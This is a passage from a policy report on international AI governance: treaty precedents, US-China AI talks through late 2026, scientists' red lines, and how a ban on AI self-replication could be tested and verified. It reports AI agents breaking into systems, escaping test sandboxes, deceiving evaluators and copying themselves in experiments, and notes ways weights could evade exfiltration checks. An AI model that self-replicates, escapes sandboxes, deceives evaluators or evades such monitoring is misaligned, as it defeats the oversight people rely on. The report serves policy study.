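| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes: large radars and launch sites | Yes: two states | Yes: the threat of retaliation | No | Binding limits until 2002 |
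| Tests outside the ground, 1963 | Yes: debris travels far | Yes: a few states | Yes: underground tests | Yes: fallout | Binding ban, without France and China |
| All nuclear tests, 1996 | Mostly: very small tests are hard to find | Yes: a few states | Partly: old data and computer models | Limited once tests moved underground | Treaty not in force, though monitoring works |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes: production and trade | Yes: a few large companies | Yes: within about ten years | Yes: the Antarctic hole | Binding limits that grew stricter |
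| Greenhouse gases, 1992 onwards | Mostly: good figures for fossil fuels | No | Few affordable ones at first | Gradual, and hard to trace to one source | Weak obligations |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Poorly: small experiments in ordinary laboratories | Yes at first | Partly: weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | No | Guidelines |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Yes at the frontier, but not for long | Depends on the rule | Some, but not the worst | Open |

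Seven cases can't prove a general law, and someone else might fill in parts of the table differently. Visible harm does not seem to be essential, because the ABM Treaty dealt with a danger that existed only in theory. Good measurement isn't enough, as the climate case shows. The availability of substitutes matches the outcomes most closely. In every case with strong, binding limits, the parties had another way to get most of what they wanted.

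AI is only partly measurable. Chips, data centres and large training runs are physical and expensive, so inspectors can count them. The abilities that worry scientists are much harder to measure, because a test can miss an ability or a model can hide it. A treaty that limited computing power would resemble a nuclear test ban that limited seismic magnitude. Both would rely on a measurable quantity staying closely related to the danger.

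AI most resembles the successful cases in having few producers. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and even fewer make the advanced chips. But models with published weights, which people can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. CFCs, by contrast, had to be made in factories, which did not become easier to copy each year.

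AI already causes visible harm through fraud and cyberattacks, and the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai cited cases of systems undermining their developers' controls. The catastrophe they fear has not happened. A smaller accident might alarm the public about AI as the Castle Bravo test did about fallout, but politicians might equally respond with measures against only that kind of accident.

The greatest difficulty is finding a substitute for what a treaty would prohibit, and how hard that is depends on the prohibition. A government that believes general AI ability will decide its economic and military future has nothing to replace it with, so a broad limit on capability resembles the climate problem more than the ozone problem. A rule against systems that copy themselves without permission would cost developers much less, because they could still sell almost all their current products. Governments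 made a similar bargain in 1963, when they gave up atmospheric nuclear tests but kept underground ones.

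## Has scientific dialogue changed what governments agree on AI?

Governments have not agreed to anything on AI comparable to the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is legally binding, but China is not a party to it, and the United States and China have agreed with each other only on political commitments or something weaker on AI safety. This makes scientists' influence hard to detect, because a treaty leaves drafts and a negotiating record, while an announcement of two or three sentences could have come from almost anyone.

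| Date | Step | What exists in writing | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | A declaration that both governments signed | Political commitment |
| 2024 to 2026 | Summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi | Further declarations, with changing groups of supporters | Political commitments |
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | No joint text | No commitment |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Separate statements that make the same point about nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
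| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | China's confirmation of a dialogue | Agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Separate announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel | Political commitment |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Nothing on military decisions | Oral understanding, as Bessent describes it |

### The summits

Siddiqui and colleagues summarise the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration as human rights, privacy, fairness, and catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The IDAIS scientists had warned of misuse and loss of control in their Oxford statement only days before the summit. Diplomats usually settle most of a summit text before the ministers arrive, so the Oxford statement probably came too late to change the declaration.

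China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges in Seoul, although the Chinese government did not join the governments' statement. The Paris declaration that the United States and United Kingdom refused to sign called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". Davies (2025) reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that experts criticised the declaration for not going far enough.

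*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes growing international engagement in the Paris and Delhi summits, which led to the New Delhi Declaration. Wider participation may make a later agreement more legitimate. But so far the summits' agreements have not become more legally binding, and the more specific steps have come from Washington and Beijing.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

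The first official US-China talks on AI went badly partly because of who attended. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

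When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima six months later, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This is the most specific limit on AI that both governments have put in writing, although they did not define human control or provide any way to check it. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side had already chosen the policy for its own reasons and negotiated only when and where to announce it, which would mean that neither country gave anything up in Lima.

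Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. But Asia Financial reported in 2024 that the talks had probably not covered nuclear launch decisions, and that Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that earlier Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva. Private experts may therefore have influenced the official meeting, and that meeting may have influenced the presidential statement. The evidence for the first influence is a general claim not attributed to any named official, and Asia Financial's report casts doubt on the second.

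### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 14 May Bessent said that the countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

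These announcements overlap less than they seem to. The official Chinese account didn't say what the dialogue would cover, so the emphasis on non-state actors came from Bessent. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda when he urged both sides to "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. In July, Chow (2026) could still report few details in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, and the governments did not formalise the dialogue until September.

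### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Afterwards Bessent announced the dialogue and his plan for an incident line. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the next step would be to define shared protocols for the most serious threats: AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological threats from non-state actors.

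Xi arrived in Washington that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House fact sheet on the summit included a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry listed the same two items in an eight-point consensus. This was firmer than May's outcome, because both governments had now announced the same things. The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

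The announcements barely defined the incident channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent being tested at an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. An American official could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but only if the laboratory had noticed the break-in and told the government, and the explanation would help only if Beijing believed it.

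In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo described much of what the channel still lacks. Each country would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Officials will have different reasons to stay silent in each case, because reporting an accident means admitting a failure, while reporting an attack by criminals may reveal how much a government's intelligence services know.

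Earlier US-China hotlines have a poor record. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about an AI alert system. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries need not trust each other before they set one up, because it requires them only to accept that both are vulnerable. That is a fair argument for building the channel, but it will help only if officials on both sides respond when contacted.

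Experts disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to binding commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo has suggested that the governments define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much. They want officials and technical experts to exchange methods regularly, without either side making its own safety work depend on the other's. They say the parties should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, though red lines might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Their approach would be easier to start, but it would not give either government a promise to hold the other to.

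Trump seemed to want even less. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its work to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the interview at length.

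No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, as VOA later pointed out. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer, and it is a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two.

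Bessent gave two versions of the rule, one requiring humans to take part in every military decision and a narrower one about "major military actions". An automatic gun that fires at an incoming missile within seconds would break the first but probably not the second. Later in the interview he used the narrower version, in which no major operation starts without a human. A general who approved an attack and then left a swarm of drones to choose the targets would satisfy this version. The understanding therefore need not conflict with the Autonomous Warfare Command that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Two bills in the US Senate would protect human judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed them.

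The leaders' commitment in Lima covered only nuclear weapons but was written down by their governments, while neither government published what was covered in Shenzhen, which was apparently far more. Yet on the same day Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk among the declaration's subjects, but does not mention AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, so a sentence on AI would have had little force.

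Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and would work together on "reasonable regulations". At the Asia-Pacific summit that brought him to Shenzhen, he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he means rules that each country adopts for itself.

Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* lists the summit's main themes as cutting administrative barriers and simplifying regulation, energy security, and new technologies. With that agenda, the summit is unlikely to produce new duties on AI developers, but the two leaders could use it to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

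### How to tell whether scientists had an influence

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. **Order.** Did the scientists make the proposal before officials did, and before anyone else whom the officials might have heard?
2. **Wording.** Did officials repeat something distinctive, such as an unusual phrase, an arbitrary number or a peculiar combination of items?
3. **Access.** Did the scientists, or someone carrying their text, reach the officials who made the decision?
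4. **Other causes.** Would the officials probably have done the same thing without the scientists?

A statement that came before an agreement may still have had no effect on it, since most proposals come after somebody else's. Matching words are weak evidence of influence if everyone in the field uses them, and one unusual shared detail is stronger evidence than several general similarities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a statement influenced a government. Officials then use a common phrase from it, which they would have done with a probability of 90% if the statement had influenced them and 60% if it had not. The observer's estimate should rise only to 27%, because 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) is about 0.27. If officials instead use an odd detail from the statement, with probabilities of 30% and 2%, the estimate should rise to 79%.

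### The London statement and the September agenda

In London in April 2026, the IDAIS participants asked states, "the US and China in particular", to coordinate against cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors about four weeks later, and in September he named both cyber and biological threats. From the timing alone, this looks like a success for the scientists.

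Others had made the same request before them. In February, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which came from their own Track II talks and called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), a collection of essays published the same month, urged Washington and Beijing to act together against the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If Bessent got the idea from unofficial experts, these may well have been the ones.

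American officials were also watching these risks by then. Between 22 and 28 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had a standing effort to watch for dangers from AI, including systems that escape control and misuse on a disastrous scale, according to *Ahead of Beijing* by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank whose staff were visiting China at the time. The effort almost certainly began before the London meeting, since the newspaper could call it "standing" within nine days of that meeting.

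The wording provides little evidence that the scientists had an influence. Diplomats have used "non-state actors" for decades, and the expression also appears in the February texts. Bessent's reported remarks include none of the London statement's distinctive features, such as the one-year forecast, the "legal compact" and the proposal for tiers of oversight modelled on biological laboratories. His later plan to exchange methods for testing models before release does resemble the London request for tests, but by then the Trump administration already had its own voluntary review for new models.

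There is also little evidence of access to officials. Tsinghua AIR's account of the London meeting mentions no briefing for Bessent or He, and the institute posted the statement on 27 May, after the Beijing summit. Officials could have received a copy earlier, since several signatories know people in government.

The most important rival cause is Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting the talks. Mythos gave China a particular reason to want the talks, because no Chinese institution belonged to the group that Anthropic was helping to defend against attacks using such flaws, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The London participants met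 ten days after the announcement and were probably reacting to Mythos too. If so, the scientists and the officials resemble each other because both were responding to the same news.

Each government also had interests largely unrelated to a shared danger. Bessent said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Chow, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued that dialogue lets Washington see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities.

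In July, about 700 AI agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The attack cannot be why Bessent raised non-state actors, since he had done so two months earlier, but it is a much better explanation for why he added uncontrollable agents to the agenda in September. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists further cases from that summer in which models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. IDAIS participants had warned of such behaviour in Shanghai a year before. But the London statement mentions loss of control only as a future risk, so the September list matches the summer's news better than it matches the London text.

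The documents therefore show that the London scientists spoke before the two summits, that others had spoken before them, and that officials were already interested. Together, the repeated statements could plausibly have made non-state actors look like a subject both governments could safely agree on. It is not known whether Bessent, He or their staff read the London statement. On this evidence, the talks would very probably have started without it.

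### The Beijing red lines and China's framework

The other case is the Chinese government's guidance to its own companies. TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that version 3.0 includes three risks that would once have seemed exotic in an official text: AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, models that deceive their evaluators, and models that break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training.

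| Risk in Framework 3.0 | Closest Beijing red line of March 2024 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | No replication or improvement without human approval and assistance | Partly: the red line also covers copying |
| Deception of evaluators | No consistent deception of designers or regulators | Closely, though the red line covers only deception about the other four lines |
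| Escape from test environments | None | Not directly; copying itself to another computer would be one way to escape |

The Beijing meeting preceded not only version 3.0 but also the first version, which TC260 issued six months after the meeting, in September 2024. In that first version, the committee already warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. This warning resembles the Beijing list more closely than anything Zhao mentions in version 3.0, and it came soon enough after the meeting that the meeting could have been a source.

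But the ideas predate the Beijing red lines. Researchers have written about machines that improve themselves since the 1960s, and about power-seeking AI since at least the 2000s, so a Chinese drafter could have found these ideas in dozens of papers. The most distinctive part of the red lines is that they require human assistance as well as approval, and nothing in Zhao's description suggests that TC260 borrowed this requirement.

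The scientists had much better access here than in the London case, since they briefed senior Chinese officials in Beijing and many of them worked in Chinese institutions. Scientists in those institutions could have suggested ideas to a drafting committee without a formal briefing, though nobody has shown that any of them did.

Chinese regulators also had more recent reasons to worry. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, including one from a Chinese laboratory, bypassed sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Officials therefore had little need for scientists to alert them to the risk when, on 1 September, the cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over frontier models that do this.

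Even if the scientists did influence the framework, it is guidance rather than a prohibition, and a company could ignore it without breaking the law. China's binding rules are mainly in its measures on generative AI services, which cover companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China and let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. According to Zhao, a developer that only publishes a model's weights may not count as offering a service. The rules also don't give an independent evaluator a continuing right to monitor a model during training, when self-improvement might first appear.

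The framework is also not an agreement with anyone. It could make one easier to reach, because Chinese negotiators can discuss deceptive models with Americans without first persuading their own ministries that such models exist. Zhao thinks incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors are the most practical places to start, and all three are on the September agenda.

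The evidence that scientific dialogue influenced the outcome is stronger here than in the London case. The dialogue came before the framework, their subjects partly match, and the signatories had real access to officials. The dialogue plausibly contributed to the first version of the framework, though how much is unknown. The incidents of 2026 are enough on their own to explain version 3.0.

### What participants and officials have said

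Direct testimony would be stronger evidence than any comparison of texts, but there is little of it, and most comes from people with a stake in the answer. Zhang said in 2024 that governments had used IDAIS statements, but he didn't name a policy. In his reported explanations of the dialogue, Bessent cites America's lead, misuse by non-state actors and the need to avoid misunderstandings, but does not credit any group of scientists.

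There is better evidence for the influence of a scientific assessment. On the eve of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank with close ties to the Chinese state, published an essay on relations with the United States. According to aisafetychina, the essay cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global problem, and pointed to Mythos as an example. The report therefore reached people who advise a government, but the essay does not show that any official acted on the report.

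Some people have close ties to both science and government, which blurs the distinction between the two. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed three IDAIS statements, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. If she has influenced Chinese policy, it may be because of her years in the foreign ministry, and the dialogues may have mattered mainly by giving her something specific to say.

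Track II experts may have contributed more to the incident channel than IDAIS did. In February the Brookings essays had called for crisis communication channels. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security studies centre, which runs the Track II dialogue with Brookings, proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and early warning. In September the American side proposed a notification system. The idea may have reached Bessent through the Chinese and American experts who had discussed it for months. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and a Treasury official looking for a modest proposal to make to a rival could have thought of it independently.

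## What would turn a scientists' red line into a binding rule?

No government has turned any of the Beijing red lines into a duty that other governments could enforce. The line on autonomous replication is a useful example, because researchers have tested models against it and campaigners have already reworded it. The scientists in Beijing wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a public appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. One of its examples is a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaigners credit the idea to Chinese and American scientists but left out the requirement for human assistance. Under their version, a company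 could let an AI agent copy itself without human help, as long as someone had authorised it.

### A test and a pass mark

Both versions prohibit an ability, and scientists have reached opposite conclusions about whether models have it. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave control of a computer to two models with published weights and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%.

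Four months later, the British AI safety institute published *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), which has 86 tasks covering four stages: obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of five models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running, and the researchers saw no credible threat of replication yet. Developers have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so neither study settles the question for 2026.

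The two teams disagreed mainly because they tested different things. The Fudan models could access their own weights and didn't have to get past any serious security. Scientists can build either test and report which stages a model fails, but only governments can decide whether the treaty should ban a model from copying itself on the same computer or only ban copies that survive on someone else's. The broader rule would catch a lot of harmless behaviour, while the narrower one might let developers carry on until their models failed only one stage.

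A test also needs a pass mark, which is a political choice about how much risk to accept. Once the limit is set, statisticians can work out how many trials are needed to show that a model meets it. Suppose the parties agree that a model must have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of replicating in a standard trial. If the real chance were exactly one in 1,000, the model would get through *n* trials without replicating with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at about 3,000 trials. A developer would need roughly 3,000 trials without replication to show, at the usual 95% confidence, that its model met the standard. For a limit of one in 100, about 300 would be enough. Automated testing would make running so many trials practical, and the Beijing signatories wanted developers and governments to invest in it, according to IDAIS.

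The sum also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which researchers increasingly doubt. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that its evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, while one that can may still be harmless in practice. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers, then designing a test to produce it. A test for replication might put the model on an isolated imitation of the internet, where it has to pay for its own servers for a month while a security team tries to remove it.

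### Which models, and whose duty?

Nobody can test every model thousands of times, so most draft treaties begin with a filter to select which models to test. Scholefield and colleagues explain that drafters favour training computation as the filter because it is easier to measure than ability and tends to rise with it. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. Researchers still disagree about whether to count computation used to improve a model after its main training or to run it.

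Replication is a bad fit for this filter. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The Meta model in the Fudan study has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

The Alibaba model comes to about 8 × 10^24. A treaty that required tests only for models above the EU's threshold would have missed both. Governments could set a lower threshold, but they would then have to supervise many more developers, including universities.

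A treaty would also have to specify what each state promises. Under a duty of result, a state breaks the treaty whenever a covered model on its territory copies itself without approval, however good its laws are. Under a duty of conduct, it breaks the treaty only if it failed to take reasonable care. Governments will accept a duty of conduct much more readily, but a state accused of breaching it will also be able to dispute the accusation much more easily. Scientists can help by describing what reasonable care involves, such as limits on an agent's permissions.

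Two further choices are entirely political. Governments must decide whether a ban covers armed forces and intelligence services. An intelligence service, for example, might want a program that spreads itself through an enemy's network. Governments must also decide who pays for damage abroad. In November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank and that her government needs an emergency switch for the AI it buys, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

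### How could anyone check?

Inspectors would have to find the models that the rule covers and determine whether any of them has copied itself. The methods that work for finding the models are mostly useless for detecting self-copying.

A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 29 days on ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were standard for this work in 2023 and 2024. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. With cooling and other equipment, the ten thousand chips would draw around 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. A thousand chips would need about 290 days but only 1.4 megawatts, roughly what a large office building uses. A developer willing to break the rule slowly therefore has a chance of avoiding detection, and newer chips improve that chance.

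A copy of a finished model is far smaller and can fit on a single server, which no satellite will find. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model in late 2024 with 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 670 gigabytes, which fit in the memory of one server with eight chips. It is easier to catch the weights as they leave. Sending 670 gigabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes about an hour and a half, but it takes more than six days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, partly to protect its weights from theft. An inspector could check such a cap and its logs without seeing the weights. A model that shrank its weights first or sent them out in small pieces would be harder to catch.

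| Means | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Models, training runs and test results that a developer admits to | Whatever the developer hides or hasn't noticed | Usable now; the EU already requires some | Low |
| Inspections | Undeclared hardware, missing logs, careless procedures | Past activity that left no honest record | Routine for nuclear plants, untried for an AI treaty | High |
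| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Large sites and, with devices on the chips, large training runs | Small clusters; a copy on one server | Good for large sites; most of the chip devices are unbuilt or untested | Low from outside, higher on the chips |
| Secure evaluation | Whether a model can replicate in a test | Abilities that the model conceals | Parts exist, but no rival states use them on each other | Low if the design works |

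Declarations are the easiest place to start, because a false declaration is itself a breach that later evidence can expose. Even these would be new for many companies. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases over one year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

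Inspections can also cover people. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read a nuclear plant's documents and interview its staff to judge whether the staff take safety seriously. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers want similar audits of AI developers. An engineer who has seen an unreported escape is probably an inspector's best possible source, and whistleblower protection costs little. But an inspector who can question engineers can also learn how they build their best models.

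For chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough account. It describes six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a cheat would have to defeat: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices don't exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident, and argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. Both may be right about large training runs, but their claims give little reason to think a ban on replication could be verified, because a breach may involve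 only one server.

Secure evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secrets, comes closest to checking directly for what the red line prohibits. If a government won't give foreigners access to its companies' models, the alternative is for each country's institute to test domestic models and for the others to accept the results. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty would probably need such mutual recognition. It works well between allies, but between Washington and Beijing it would amount to each government officially declaring that its own models comply. China would also have to choose a single institution as its tester. In 2024, researchers identified five Chinese institutions that between them did the work of an AI safety institute.

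### After a breach

A laboratory that accidentally loses control of a copy of an AI system should call for help at once, but the treaty's penalties could discourage this. If F is the penalty for concealing an escape, q the chance of discovery, and R the penalty for reporting it honestly, a self-interested state reports only if R is less than qF. For example, if F is 10 and q is 0.3, R must be below 3. Governments would therefore do well to keep the penalty for a promptly reported escape very low.

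Scientists can trace where a copy went and advise on how to stop it, but they can't order a cloud company in a third country to shut down a customer's server. Governments would have to promise in advance to help one another do this. Governments also control the heavier penalties, and the most plausible of these is loss of trade. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

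The rule would also need revision, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjust their limits on ozone-depleting substances without new ratifications. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and a vetoed Californian bill all let an agency change the threshold. Scientists can say when a test has stopped working or a filter has become too loose, but governments have to decide whether a majority of other countries may tighten the rule for them. They should also allow for loosening it, since authorised copying may become an ordinary part of how AI agents work.

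### The treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI shows how far states have been willing to go toward binding rules. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that its negotiators came from the Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. The member states' foreign ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and the signatories now include the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. Armenia signed in January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026).

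The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies, but may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to them or take other suitable measures. States must protect elections and democratic institutions, and scale their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. Where appropriate, they must also ensure that people can identify AI-generated content.

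The convention's exemptions exclude much of what the IDAIS scientists worry about. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That research exemption would normally cover a model that copied itself inside a laboratory, but it might not cover one that broke into a hospital's network during a test.

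The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has a clause that resembles a procedure for red lines. Each state must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each state judges this for itself, and the clause covers only how AI is used, whereas a red line on replication concerns what a system does. Parties report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

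The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. The European Parliament has since approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's member governments still had to give their final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The convention is the first binding treaty on AI, but it may not yet be in force, because neither that vote nor Armenia's signature is enough to bring it into effect.

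### Two draft treaties

Researchers and campaigners have proposed stricter treaties. Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers build powerful models if they pass audits. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, one of the drafts they reviewed, would take most development of such models away from companies.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation |
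|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above a set amount of computation | Training above 10^23 operations, with a second limit at 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Duty | Audits of the model, the developer's information security and its management | Above the first limit, only a joint international laboratory may develop models; above the second, nobody may |
| Enforcement | A network of AI safety institutes, which can pause development if the risk is unacceptable | An international commission |

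According to outside estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Bilge's treaty would have barred companies from training even GPT-3, and the joint laboratory would have had to stop soon after GPT-4. The treaty would require every leading AI company to give up its main business.

Bilge's treaty, however, hardly depends on tests. Inspectors would measure computation, so their findings would not change if a model hid its abilities. The conditional treaty would cost developers far less, but it works only if auditors can recognise an unacceptable risk. For replication, they would first have to settle the dispute between the Fudan and British tests. The proposal combines measures that governments can start now with a structure that adapts as the research improves, which is sensible given the state of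 the tests. The power to pause would still be hard to obtain, because a legislature would have to let an international network stop one of its country's most valuable companies, and China is outside the existing network.

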